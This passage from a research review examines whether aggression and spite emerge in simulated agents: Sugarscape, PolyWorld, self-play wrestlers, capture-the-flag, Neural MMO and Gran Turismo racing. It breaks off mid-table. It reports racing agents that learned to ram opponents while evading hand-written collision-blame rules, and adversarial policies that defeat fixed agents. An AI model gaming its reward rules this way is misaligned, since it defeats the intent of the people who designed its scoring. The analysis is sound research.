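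Spite can be unstable even when players can see each other's preferences. Dekel and colleagues allow players to have any preferences, and find that an outcome must then be efficient to be stable. In the spiteful fishery, where everyone earns 13.5, a new type that recognised its own kind could catch 4.5 against spiteful players but only 3 against each other. Two players of this type would earn 18 each, so the type would spread. Possajennikov's model excludes such a type because its players' preferences differ only in how much weight they put on the other's payoff. Models that restrict preferences in this way therefore overstate the case for stable spite.

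Hidden preferences also don't remove the small-population effect. In the fishery, the hidden spiteful player earns less than the usual 16 in a large population but more than the 8 its rival earns, so spite would still spread if those two were the only competitors.

Macé and colleagues suggest that machine learning training might similarly favour a spiteful objective because it makes other agents give way. They propose removing games like Chicken from training, since these reward a player for making its opponent back down. But they doubt that other agents would respond much to changes in an AI's spitefulness, partly because those agents may not know what shaped its preferences. If other agents respond little, the commitment mechanism would also be weaker.

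### Aggression in artificial life

Artificial-life researchers build simulated worlds whose inhabitants eat, reproduce and die. In some, the inhabitants can also attack each other, though how much of this aggression the programmers built in varies from world to world.

Epstein and Axtell wrote it in completely. Their Sugarscape, described in *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996), is a grid where agents gather sugar and burn some of it to stay alive. An optional combat rule divides them into two tribes. On its turn, an agent looks along the grid as far as its vision allows and does the following:

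1. It rules out any place occupied by its own tribe or by a richer member of the other tribe.
2. It values each remaining place at the sugar growing there, plus the occupant's wealth up to a fixed maximum.
3. It rules out places where, after the raid, a member of the other tribe within sight would be richer than it and could retaliate.
4. It moves to the most valuable place left, choosing the nearest if several tie, takes the sugar and kills any occupant.

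If there were no maximum, an agent with 20 units of sugar would value a square at 12 when the square had 2 units and a rival on it held 10. It would attack unless it saw a better square or a member of the rival's tribe with more than 32 units nearby. Because the rule is fixed, these agents don't learn to fight and can't stop. Researchers can use the model to study what raiding does to a population, but its runs are not evidence that raiding would arise without the rule. The harm is also entirely instrumental, because an agent attacks only to get sugar. Researchers have since put language models, which have no such rule, into a similar world.

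Yaeger's PolyWorld, from *PolyWorld: Life in a New Context* (1994), leaves more to evolution. Each creature has a small neural network that receives a colour image of what lies ahead and controls a few basic behaviours, including eating, mating and fighting. Yaeger built in the ability to fight and its effects. Creatures lose energy when others attack them, and the dead become food. The creatures' genes determine how the network is wired, and so how often a creature fights and which others it attacks. A creature also looks redder the harder it tries to fight, so others could evolve to avoid it.

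One of the populations that evolved became known as the indolent cannibals. Its members stayed in one place, mated with each other and ate their own offspring. Parents in that version of the world lost no energy by giving birth, so eating their offspring gave them a net gain in energy. Deducting the offspring's energy from the parents would remove this incentive without changing the creatures' ability to attack.

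In newer simulated worlds, designers also supply the attack and leave its use to evolution, but at a much larger scale. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* simulates populations of more than 60,000 agents, each with its own evolved neural network. The agents have no reward function, and they reproduce or die depending on how well they manage. They evolved to use the attack for predation, and they attacked less when each blow did less damage.

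The small-population effect is unlikely to explain attacks in a world that large. If all 60,000 agents competed equally, a harmful act with no other benefit would have to reduce the victim's fitness about 60,000 times as much as the attacker's. Agents compete mostly with their neighbours, so the effective number of competitors could be far smaller, but gaining food or space from an attack would be a much simpler explanation. An experimenter could test the two explanations separately by making the dead inedible, keeping food plentiful, and varying how many agents compete for the same places.

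It is also hard to tell what an agent with this kind of evolved network finds rewarding, because the network turns observations into actions and selection acts on the result, with no separate record of reward. Leimar and Bshary's dominance model is more informative on this point because its animals inherited a reward for aggression. They learned whom to fight partly from this reward, which came from the act itself, although it had evolved because winning fights led to more offspring.

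## Wrestling and capture-the-flag agents trained by self-play

DeepMind trained a population of capture-the-flag agents in which selection for winning doubled the reward that agents got for tagging opponents. This is the closest parallel in machine learning to the inherited reward for aggression in Leimar and Bshary's model. A year earlier, simulated wrestlers at OpenAI had learned to attack without a reward for any particular attack.

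Both systems are contests, so the main questions are exactly what their designers rewarded and whether the agents would keep attacking when it no longer helped them win.

### What the wrestlers were rewarded for

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) introduced four physical contests for two kinds of simulated body, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. In the sumo contest, a wrestler wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of a round ring. The winner gets 1,000 points and the loser gets −1,000.

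If the match is a draw, both wrestlers get −1,000, so the game is not strictly zero-sum. This rule encourages attacks. Suppose a weak wrestler can either keep its distance and draw every match, or attack, winning one match in ten and losing the rest. If a draw were worth 0, it would average 800 points less per match by attacking. With a draw at −1,000, it averages 200 points more by attacking, and any chance of winning would make attacking worthwhile. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Policies* that a match is also a draw if a wrestler falls before its opponent has touched it, so a wrestler cannot win by waiting for its opponent to trip.

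Beginners can barely stand, so they almost never win and learn little from the result of a match. Bansal and colleagues therefore added an early reward at every step and gradually phased it out:

reward = α × early reward + (1 − α) × match result

The match result affects the reward only at the last step. The weight α on the early reward falls to zero over the first 500 rounds of training, and agents typically receive some early reward for 10–15% of their training. For a humanoid wrestler, the early reward is 5 points if it is upright or −5 if it has fallen, minus its distance from the centre of the ring and small penalties for effort and impacts. No term refers to the opponent, and the impact penalty slightly discourages collisions.

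The researchers also trained agents that kept the early reward throughout training, alongside the match result, to check how much it mattered. In sumo, these agents learned only to stand and move towards the centre, and they lost clearly to agents whose early reward had ended. The fighting therefore came mainly from the reward for winning.

### Past opponents and learned moves

When wrestlers always trained against the latest version of their opponent, one pulled ahead early and the other never caught up. Bansal and colleagues instead picked opponents at random from older versions.

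The best range of past opponents to train against depended on the agent's body. Humanoids did best against versions from the more recent half of training, winning 63% of their matches against agents trained in other ways, compared with 25% for humanoids trained only against the latest version. Ants did best when their opponents came from the whole of training, winning 50%, compared with 34% for those trained only against the latest version. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained humanoid makes a poor opponent because it falls over within a few steps, whereas even a randomly moving ant is a reasonable opponent in a small ring.

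OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* also reports that agents became so closely fitted to particular opponents that they failed against new ones. Training three policies together as a pool made the humanoid wrestlers more robust but made little difference to the ants.

These are some of the moves that emerged:

| Contest | How to win | Attacking or blocking | Defending or evading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo | Knock the opponent down or push it out | Humanoids knocked opponents with their heads, and one learned to charge | A stable stance, and stepping aside at the edge of the ring |
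| Run to Goal | Reach the opposite side first | Ants blocked opponents and toppled them with their legs | Ants braced themselves, and humanoids tried to avoid each other |
| You Shall Not Pass | One agent must get past the other | The blocker raised a hand | The runner ducked |

The most relevant example of unrewarded harm comes from the ants in Run to Goal, which learned to topple each other even though an agent can win the race without touching its opponent. Humanoids had the same reward for winning but mostly ran past each other, perhaps because a two-legged body is more likely to fall in a collision. As in Gathering, whether agents attacked depended partly on their abilities.

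The scoring also affected how agents attacked. In You Shall Not Pass, a blocker that stops the runner gets 1,000 points if it is still standing at the end, but 0 if it has fallen, so it has little reason to throw itself at the runner and bring both of them down.

Bansal and colleagues describe these moves from videos without counting them, and note that different training runs often produced different behaviour. Their descriptions therefore show that this training can produce such moves, but not how often it does.

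### The wind test

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether a humanoid wrestler's skills would carry over to having no opponent. They put it in the ring alone, set its observations of the opponent to zero and pushed it with simulated wind. The pushes, either towards the centre of the ring or away from it, came every 50 steps and faded in between. For comparison, they pushed a humanoid that had learned to walk by itself. The table gives the average number of steps each agent lasted, out of a maximum of 500.

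| Force of each push | Wrestler | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 | 179 |
| 300 | 327 | 139 |
| 400 | 247 | 116 |
| 500 | 181 | 103 |
| 600 | 123 | 95 |

The wrestler stayed up longer than the walkers at every push strength, though only slightly longer against the strongest pushes. OpenAI's blog post exaggerates the contrast by saying that the walkers fell over immediately. The walkers had 50 steps to steady themselves before the first push, and they stayed up for about 45 to 130 steps after it on average.

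The comparison may still favour the wrestler, because a walking body is probably easier to topple than one in a fighting stance. An agent that had learned to stand still by itself would be a better comparison. The researchers also seem to have tested only one agent of each kind, so the results may not hold for other training runs.

The wrestler's balance transferred, since an agent that stays upright when an opponent shoves it can use the same skill against wind. There was no opponent in the ring during the test, so it provides no evidence about a wish to harm.

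Testing for such a wish would require a second body that the wrestler gained nothing by attacking. For example, the researchers could reward the wrestler for walking to a marker while a motionless humanoid stood well off the route. After long training on this task, they could check whether the wrestler still made a detour to knock the humanoid over, even though this delayed its reward.

### Opponents that win without physical contact

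Agents trained to win do not always learn to fight. Gleave and colleagues trained new opponents to beat the agents that Bansal and colleagues had released, whose policies they kept fixed. In You Shall Not Pass, the new blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner then often fell over without being touched.

The blocker's wins depended on the runner seeing its position. When Gleave and colleagues replaced that information with a fixed value, the runner won almost every time. When they instead trained the runner to cope with this blocker, its easier method stopped working and physical interference returned. A newly trained blocker learned to trip the runner by lying on the ground.

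The scoring also affects this result. Gleave and colleagues counted any runner that failed to cross the line as a win for the blocker, while the original scoring gave the blocker no reward if it had fallen. They also dropped the sumo rule that a match is a draw if a wrestler falls without being touched. Rewarding wins reinforces whatever makes the opponent lose under the rules used, and counting only blows would miss an agent that wins by making its opponent fall without touching it.

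### Newer fighting robots

Researchers still use sumo to train agents. For instance, *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) has a version for simulated ants, in which an agent loses when its opponent pushes it out of a square arena. Many newer systems reward parts of the attack as well as the win.

In *Learning cooperative behaviours in adversarial multi-agent systems*, Wang, Das and Millard (2023) trained a simulated robot to team up with a partner against a third robot. It got 500 points if its team won and −400 if its team lost, plus a reward at each step when the opponent moved backwards. Unlike the wrestlers trained by Bansal and colleagues, a robot with this reward can benefit from driving an opponent back even in a match it never wins.

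In the sumo game from *HARL-A* (2025), four-legged robots first learn to walk, then to push a block out of the ring, and finally to push out opponents. They have therefore practised much of the attack before they meet another robot, and the trained policy may respond to an opponent much as it would to a block that pushes back.

In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained humanoid robots to box. The robots first learned to imitate about 30 minutes of movement data from professional boxers. They then practised against an opponent that stood still, with rewards for facing it, approaching it, getting within striking distance and landing hits. After this, they trained against each other. A bout ends when any part of a robot except its feet touches the ground.

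Yin and colleagues measured how often attempted strikes landed with a force above 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram object. They also measured how much of the time a robot spent facing its opponent within striking range, so that a robot that avoided the fight would score badly. All the robots in this comparison faced the same kind of opponent:

| Training | Strikes that landed | Time in range and facing opponent |
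|---|---|---|
| Practice against a motionless opponent only | 21% | 45% |
| Competition without that practice | 5% | 12% |
| Practice, then competition | 68.5% | 82.4% |

Competition made the boxing robots much more effective attackers, but only after they had been given basic striking skills. Bansal's wrestlers needed only an early reward for standing near the centre. The boxing robots are weaker evidence that aggression emerges by itself, because their designers gave them the ability to punch and rewarded them for landing punches.

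The policies, trained in simulation, also worked on two real Unitree G1 humanoids, which exchanged blows in a room with motion-tracking cameras. Yin and colleagues did not test what the robots would do near someone who was not boxing.

### How selection set the reward for tagging

The designers rewarded the capture-the-flag agents directly for attacking opponents, but selection among the agents determined the size of the reward. The game comes from Quake III Arena, a first-person video game. Each team tries to bring the other team's flag back to its own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can attack opponents by tagging them, which sends them back to their base after a delay and makes them drop any flag they are carrying.

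Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents in teams of two on randomly generated maps. An agent rewarded only for the result of the match learned nothing, because a single result gives little information about which of its 4,500 actions helped. The researchers therefore gave agents rewards or penalties for 13 kinds of event during the game, and each agent had its own weights that set the amounts.

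| Event | Sign of starting weight | Standard Quake III points |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tags an opponent carrying the flag | + | 2 |
| Agent tags an opponent without the flag | + | 1 |
| Agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| Agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| Agent returns the flag | + | 1 |
| Teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| Teammate picks up or returns the flag (two events) | + | 0 |
| Opponents capture, pick up or return the flag (three events) | − | 0 |
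| Opponent tags the agent, with or without the flag (two events) | − | 0 |

Some comparison agents used the standard points as their reward. The main agents started with weights of random size, between 0.1 and 10, with the signs shown in the table.

Jaderberg and colleagues then adjusted the weights through population-based training, which combines learning with selection. Thirty agents learned at the same time by playing with and against each other. Periodically, the system did the following for an agent A:

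1. It picked another agent, B, and used past results to estimate how often a team of two As would beat a team of two Bs.
2. If A's chance of winning was too low, A copied B's policy, weights and learning settings.
3. Each copied weight or setting then had a 5% chance of changing, usually by 20% up or down.
4. A played 1,000 games before the system could change its weights again.

The paper gives the threshold in step 2 as a 70% chance of winning, but IEEE Spectrum describes it as 70% of the other agent's chance. Each agent learned to maximise its reward from the events, while selection favoured agents whose teams won.

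The paper shows how three of the 13 weights changed. The weight on picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. The weights are relative, and the paper does not give all the final values, so we cannot tell how many tags were worth one capture.

The designers made the reward for tagging positive from the start, so selection did not create it. Selection also could not have removed the reward or turned it into a penalty, because raising or lowering a weight by 20% can never make it zero or change its sign. It could have made the reward very small, since eleven cuts in a row would reduce a weight to less than a tenth of its size, while four increases in a row would double it.

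The doubling suggests that a larger reward for tagging helped agents win, but does not prove it. When an agent copied a better one, it copied the whole policy and all the reward weights. A high tagging weight could therefore have spread because an agent that had it happened to be good at something else, such as navigation. Chance would be a less likely explanation if the weight also doubled in several separately trained populations.

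### Whether tagging stood in for winning

Jaderberg and colleagues call the internal reward a "proxy for winning". Their training method supports this description, because the number of opponents an agent tagged affected its selection only through its team's results.

Tagging also helped the agents win. Their tags succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48% for human players. When the researchers cancelled some of the successful tags, reducing accuracy to about 40%, the agents' chance of beating a team of scripted bots fell from about 100% to 90%. The penalty for opposing captures rose alongside the reward for tagging, and agents spent more time defending their base late in training. Stopping opponents probably mattered more once both teams became good at taking flags.

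For the individual agent, however, a tag brings reward whether or not it helps the team. The standard Quake points can illustrate the difference, since the evolved values are unknown. The agents act 15 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99, so a capture 20 seconds away is worth 6 × 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.29 now. Suppose the agent first spends 5 seconds tagging an opponent who poses no threat, which delays the capture by the same time:

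0.99⁷⁵ + 6 × 0.99³⁷⁵ ≈ 0.61

The detour more than doubles the agent's expected reward even though it only delays its team, so the harm is instrumental rather than spiteful. If the agent made such detours often enough to lose matches, selection would tend to replace it with an agent whose weights were better suited to winning.

Some evidence suggests that the agents did not tag excessively. *Capture the Flag*, a 2019 update by Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, describes agents trained with a delay of 267 milliseconds, similar to human reaction times. These agents tagged opponents about as often as human players did but handled flags more, and strong human players won only 21% of their games against them. Human participants also rated the agents as more collaborative than other people. This suggests that the agents treated teammates well, but none of the 13 events involved tagging a teammate,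 so the agents had never received a reward for it.

The main test outside the full game was "fetch", in which two agents collect flags with no opponents. The table gives the average number of flags per match.

| Agent | Flags |
|---|---|
| Population trained on standard Quake points | 14 |
| Same design with evolved weights | 23 |
| Full agent, with evolved weights and a better memory system | 37 |
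| Full agent trained only on fetch | 44 |

The first two rows differ only in the source of the rewards, so evolved weights seem to have produced better flag collectors than the standard points did. But fetch has the same limitation as the wind test. It has no opponents to tag, so it can measure navigation and teamwork but not whether an agent would tag someone for no benefit. DeepMind later extended its methods to other Quake III games, but in those, as in capture the flag, tagging opponents can be useful.

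A better test would add players to the fetch task who look like opponents but cannot tag anyone or touch a flag. Tagging them would take time away from collecting flags. The agents receive their previous reward as an input, so the researchers could vary whether a tag produces that signal. They could then continue training with rewards only for flags, and measure how long the agents keep tagging harmless players and how many fewer flags they collect as a result.

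## Foraging and combat in worlds with many agents

Agents in capture the flag meet opponents in every match, and stopping them usually helps the team, but an agent in a survival game can do well without meeting anyone. *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes a survival game built at OpenAI and modelled on massively multiplayer online role-playing games. Up to 128 agents search a map for food and water, and they can kill each other to take it. As the map became more crowded, the main reported change was that agents spread out. But in a later version, the researchers counted about one kill per agent.

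### Food, water and weapons

An agent starts at the edge of the map with 32 units of food, 32 of water and 10 of health, and uses one unit each of food and water per step. It loses 1 health per step when it has no food and another 1 when it has no water, so an agent that never eats or drinks dies after about 37 steps.

Water is unlimited but only available in certain places. Stepping onto a forest square gives an agent 5 food and strips the square, which then has a 2.5% chance of regrowing at each step and so takes 40 steps on average. One agent therefore needs all the food from about eight forest squares, and 128 agents need about a thousand squares.

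At each step an agent can both move and attack:

| Attack | Damage | Range in squares | Other effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 10 | 1 | None |
| Range | 2 | 1–2 | None |
| Mage | 1 | 1–3 | Target cannot move for two steps |

Each point of damage transfers one unit of food and one of water from the target to the attacker. A melee hit kills even an agent at full health and gives the attacker 10 units of each, as much food as two forest squares provide. New agents are immune for their first 15 steps.

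The agents get a reward of 1 for every step they stay alive and nothing for a hit or a kill, so killing benefits an agent only if it helps that agent survive. Killing a rival leaves more food on the map, but any of the other agents might eat it, as in the commons game. Stolen food goes directly to the attacker, so robbery is probably the stronger incentive.

A simple calculation shows when robbery is worth the risk. Suppose an agent would live T more steps if it left a neighbour alone. If it moves in to attack, it has a chance p of striking first and gaining 10 steps' worth of supplies, and otherwise it dies. Ignoring discounting, attacking pays when

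p(T + 10) > T, or equivalently T < 10p/(1 − p)

An agent with an even chance of striking first gains by attacking only if it has fewer than 10 steps to live. If its chance of striking first is 90%, it gains with fewer than 90 steps left. An even fight is therefore worth starting only for an agent that is close to starving. The calculation leaves out the chance that the neighbour attacks anyway, so it overstates how safe it is to leave the neighbour alone.

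### How agents responded to crowding

Suarez and colleagues trained groups of up to 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents. The groups had one, two, four and eight policies respectively, with up to 16 agents sharing each policy. The researchers call the agents that share a policy a population. They then merged pairs of groups into one world and compared how long the agents lived.

Agents from the larger group always lived longer, even though each of their populations supplied a smaller share of the training data in each update, which should have made learning harder. However, the larger groups also contained more populations, so the result does not separate the effect of crowding from the effect of more varied opponents.

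Suarez and colleagues ran further tests on a single fixed map and found that larger groups of agents covered more of it. They argue that agents explored only because others were competing with them, since a lone agent can easily survive near its starting point. The trend was much weaker on randomly generated maps, where groups of every size explored well.

With more populations, agents also split into separate areas. A single population tended to follow one deep path into the map, whereas eight populations took many shallower ones. The researchers suggest that agents cannot outcompete others with the same policy, so each population does best in an area with enough food for all its members. A follow-up paper, *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020), describes the available exploration strategies as saturated at 32 populations. The evidence that populations separate comes from maps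 of where agents went, with no numerical measure.

To test avoidance more directly, the researchers calculated how an agent's estimate of its future survival would change if a second agent stood on each nearby square in turn. After only a few minutes of training, the results formed a bull's-eye around the agent, which the paper interprets as avoidance.

Avoidance is therefore the best-documented response to crowding. It is also to be expected, because agents that stay close risk a fatal melee hit and lose little by walking away while there is uneaten food elsewhere. It is unclear whether avoidance was also more common than attack, because the study does not report how the rate of attacks changed with the number of agents.

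The design also favoured avoidance. Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that agents separate clearly only if meeting others is unfavourable, and that they ensured it was when measuring exploration. When agents had mixed incentives to fight, their areas separated less cleanly. The listed actions include standing still but not refraining from attack, and in the main experiments the game automatically aimed at the weakest agent. An agent next to another would apparently hit it whichever attack it chose, so it could avoid fighting only by keeping away.

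Agents can learn to spread out without danger, though. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, trained groups of up to 4, 32 or 256 agents with combat switched off. Competition for food was enough for the largest groups to learn to search the whole map, while the smallest groups stayed near their starting places.

### Killing for resources and fighting in defence

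In the 2019 experiments, agents learned to use melee effectively and to attack opportunistically from the edge of their range. The best sign that they attacked to get food and water comes from preliminary runs in which agents chose their own targets. In these runs, an agent's estimate of its own survival rose when another agent was within attack range, rather than falling as in the bull's-eye pattern.

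Defence is harder to identify because an agent can use the mage attack either to freeze a pursuer and escape or to hold a victim in place for a melee hit. The 2020 paper describes keeping aggressors away with this attack as a strategy that the rules allow foragers, but it does not count how often agents used it. Researchers could distinguish the two uses by recording whether an agent moves away from a frozen opponent or towards it.

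In the 2020 version, fighting also raised an agent's combat skills and maximum health, so an agent could gain from a fight even if it needed no food. Agents still received no reward for harming others, since the reward was now −1 at death and 0 otherwise.

The 2021 paper used the same kind of reward and reported kills. In the table, each kind of agent plays only against copies of itself. Scripted agents follow fixed rules written by the researchers. The small map held up to 256 agents and the large one up to 1,024.

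| Agent | Small map: steps survived | Small map: kills per agent | Large map: steps survived | Large map: kills per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained forager | 132 | 0 | 356 | 0 |
| Trained fighter | 52 | 1.00 | 57 | 0.96 |
| Scripted forager | 252 | 0 | 3,224 | 0 |
| Scripted fighter | 77 | 0.69 | 426 | 0.71 |

The foragers could not attack, so their zero kills are not a finding. The trained fighters averaged about one kill per agent, and since each kill ends one life, other agents must have caused nearly all the deaths. The fact that agents spread out when crowded is therefore not evidence that they will rarely kill each other when they can.

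The trained fighters killed each other almost as often on the large map, which had 16 times as much area per agent. On that map they got only about 3 squares from their starting places on average.

Comparing the two kinds of scripted agent gives the clearest estimate of how much fighting harms a group, because both search for food in the same way. The fighter also attacks agents that seem weaker and flees from stronger aggressors. Adding these rules cut average survival by 70% on the small map and 87% on the large one.

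Yet the trained fighter did better than the scripted forager in mixed tournaments. Suarez and colleagues gave the fighter a skill rating of 1,150 and the forager 900, on a scale where a difference of 100 means a 95% chance of winning. When each kind lived only with its own, foragers survived almost five times as long as fighters. Together, these results resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma, though confirming it would require the survival times of both kinds in mixed groups.

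During training, the trained fighters first learned to forage, then to fight each other, at which point average survival fell. Finally, they learned to seek out computer-controlled characters that do not fight back and that yield combat experience and armour when defeated. This preference for safe and profitable targets suggests instrumental harm more than hostility towards rivals.

### When the designers reward attacks

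A survival reward did not always lead to fighting. In another 2021 experiment, agents in teams of four shared a reward, and they learned nothing significant until the researchers prevented attacks on teammates and added a reward for attacking opponents. The agents then split into pairs to fight other pairs. Because attacks were rewarded, this result provides little evidence about unrewarded aggression.

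Some competitions based on Neural MMO also rewarded kills. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest between teams of eight agents. A team earned 4 points if one of its agents defeated one player, 10 for three players and 21 for six. The maximum score across all four tasks was 84. Four entrants had totals close to 69, but one of them relied mainly on killing, while another did better at foraging and collecting equipment.

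*The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes a later 2022 contest that made survival the goal again. The organisers trained three kinds of opponent for entrants to play against. "Reckless" agents learned basic skills, including attacking, from general rewards. Further training with an extra reward produced "ruthless" agents, and further training with penalties produced "coward" agents, which never struck stronger rivals first. Changing the reward can therefore make an agent more selective about whom it attacks, even after it has learned to attack, though an agent that avoids fights it would probably lose is being cautious rather than showing concern for others.

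In the next version, *Neural MMO 2.0*, Suárez, Isola and colleagues (2023) replaced the single survival goal with a system of tasks, partly because they thought such a broad goal favours a few dominant strategies. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two winning entries completed about 25% of their tasks when all the leading entries shared a world. One winning team rewarded its agents for the damage they inflicted, while the other rewarded a range of game events, including causing damage. The second team also tried discouraging damage to other players, to help its agents live longer, but this did not significantly improve its results.

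The contest results list completed tasks but not deaths, so we cannot tell whether the better entries killed more. The results suggest that entrants saw fighting as a useful skill to encourage, even though most tasks were not about combat.

A reward can also depend on who the other agents are. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes giving "genes" to agents in Neural MMO and rewarding each agent for the survival of agents that share its genes. In one hypothetical example, type A shares 60% of its genes with types B and C, which share only 20% with each other. If scarcity made agents cooperate only with those sharing more than half their genes, B and C would probably learn to attack each other, while A cooperated with both.

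### Predation in other simulated worlds

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* simulates the evolution of more than 60,000 agents without any reward. An attack kills every agent in a three-by-three area in front of the attacker. Their resources fall to the ground, where the attacker can then eat them. Unlike in Neural MMO, an agent that attacks cannot eat or move in the same step.

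The researchers compared agents that could see their surroundings with blind ones, in four runs of each kind per world size:

| World size in squares | Sighted: share of steps spent attacking | Sighted: kills per attack | Blind: share of steps spent attacking | Blind: kills per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 1.4% | 0.76 | 2.1% | 0.69 |
| 512 × 512 | 1.5% | 0.75 | 4.5% | 0.38 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 1.5% | 0.73 | 6.5% | 0.24 |

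In the two larger worlds, blind agents attacked three to four times as often as sighted ones. Their kills per agent, roughly estimated by multiplying the two averages, were only about one and a half times as high. As with beam use in Gathering, counting attacks would exaggerate the difference in harm.

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* interprets the sighted agents' rare but accurate attacks as specialised predation. Sight may also have helped agents avoid each other, since blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters and sighted ones almost never did. In such a cluster, even an unaimed attack could kill several agents at once. Populations grew larger when the researchers weakened the attack.

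Predator-prey models usually reward killing directly. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes one with a rock-paper-scissors structure, where each species preys on a second and is prey to a third. Agents of the same species learn together, with rewards for survival and successful predation. They learned to escape their predators and stay near their prey. In Neural MMO, any agent can be predator or prey to any other, so whether to approach or avoid a neighbour depends on which of the two is likely to win.

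According to the same review, learning by predators tends to stabilise simulated ecosystems, whereas learning by prey often makes populations fluctuate and sometimes collapse.

### Separating scarcity from the design of the weapons

In all these worlds, the designers supplied the attack and decided what agents would gain from it. In 2019, Suarez and colleagues deliberately made melee too powerful to check that agents would learn to use it. The paper on version 2.0 describes its combat as an abstract game element that does not represent real violence. High kill rates therefore show that agents learn to use an effective weapon, but not how often they would invent one or use a weaker one.

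The effect of scarcity is also less clear than in Gathering. The Neural MMO experiments varied the number of agents, which changes the danger each agent faces as well as the food available to it. The evolutionary study varied the supply of resources, but only in runs where agents could not attack.

Neural MMO's settings are easy to change, so researchers could test these effects separately. They could vary how fast forest regrows, keeping combat on and the number of agents fixed, and count kills. In other runs, they could keep the damage but stop attackers from taking food and water, to measure how much of the killing is done for those resources. To run the spite test described for the orchard, they would also have to remove the skill gained from fighting, add an option not to attack, and protect the agents being tested from attack, so that self-defence could not explain any remaining killing.

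## Racing and tournaments, where finishing ahead is the goal

A racing driver, unlike an agent in Neural MMO, has to finish ahead of someone, either by going faster or by slowing the others down. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), an agent that learned to do both in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation 4 racing game. Its developers at Sony AI spent much of their effort on stopping it from hitting other cars.

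### Rewards for progress, passing and clean driving

Ten times a second, GT Sophy chooses how to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. Its reward is a weighted sum of these terms:

| Term | Amount at each step, before weighting |
|---|---|
| Course progress | Plus the metres advanced along the track, unless off course |
| Passing | Plus the metres gained on each nearby opponent, or minus the metres lost |
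| Any collision | Minus 1 while touching another car, whoever caused it |
| Rear-end collision | Minus the squared difference in velocity when hitting a car in front |
| Unsporting collision (Sarthe track only) | Minus 1 for a collision that is probably the agent's fault |
| Driving errors | Penalties for leaving the course, touching walls and, on two of the three tracks, sliding the tyres |

With the progress term alone, GT Sophy learned to follow a fast enough opponent and collect reward without risking a crash. The passing term rewarded overtaking. This term covers opponents from 20 metres behind the agent to 40 metres ahead and counts any change in the gap, so GT Sophy gains as much from a rival spinning off the track as from driving better itself.

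*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) lists the weights of a similar reward used to train a later agent. The agent earns 1 point for each metre of progress and 3 for each metre gained on a nearby rival, and loses 6 for contact with another car. With one rival nearby, it therefore gains 4 points for each metre it advances and loses 3 for each metre the rival advances. Apart from the collision penalties, this is the same as reward mixing with w = −0.75.

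A collision can also gain the agent more points than the penalties deduct. If a nudge at nearly equal speed drops a rival from level with the agent to 20 metres behind, the agent gains 60 points, which would offset the penalties for ten steps of contact, or one second. This calculation leaves out any speed the agent loses in the collision and the points it loses if the rival catches up.

### Why blame is hard to score

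Human judges, called stewards, decide which collisions deserve a penalty. They tolerate some accidental contact and consider context, such as how the contact affected the cars involved. GT Sophy received a signal when two cars touched, but no information about who was at fault. For example, if a driver brakes slightly earlier than expected, the car behind may be unable to avoid a collision and still get the penalty.

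Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that the team first penalised its agent for every collision, including those its opponents caused. The agent became too cautious, braking near opponents and giving way when they approached. An agent trained with very large penalties pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone.

The team then tried to penalise only collisions the agent caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards. Under every version of the rules, the agent learned to hit opponents in ways that avoided the penalty. Just over a week before the first public race, they tested the agents against expert drivers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. The agents rammed opponents out of the way and blocked so aggressively that they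 would have faced disqualification in the real event.

Sony AI had not rewarded its agents for ramming, but it had rewarded them for passing opponents, which ramming helped them do. It then combined a small penalty for any collision, which closed the loopholes, with larger penalties for clear-cut offences. The agents drove more cleanly, as we would expect if they had been ramming opponents in order to pass, although a large enough penalty would also suppress ramming done out of spite.

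Wurman and colleagues later trained agents without parts of the collision penalty and counted "questionable collisions", a rough measure of contact that stewards might punish. These agents were notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

The choice of training opponents also affected how agents drove. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. The research paper calls them too aggressive, but Sony AI explains that they had raced against too narrow a range of opponents to learn how to drive around others. Some of their collisions may therefore have been clumsiness rather than attacks, and the collision count includes both. Agents that trained against accident-prone opponents became uncompetitive and learned to keep away from other cars, much as agents in Neural MMO learned to avoid dangerous neighbours.

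### The races against champions

Four copies of GT Sophy raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers in July 2021 and again in October. Each event had three races, and the last, at Sarthe, counted double.

| | July 2021 | October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy's points | 70 | 104 |
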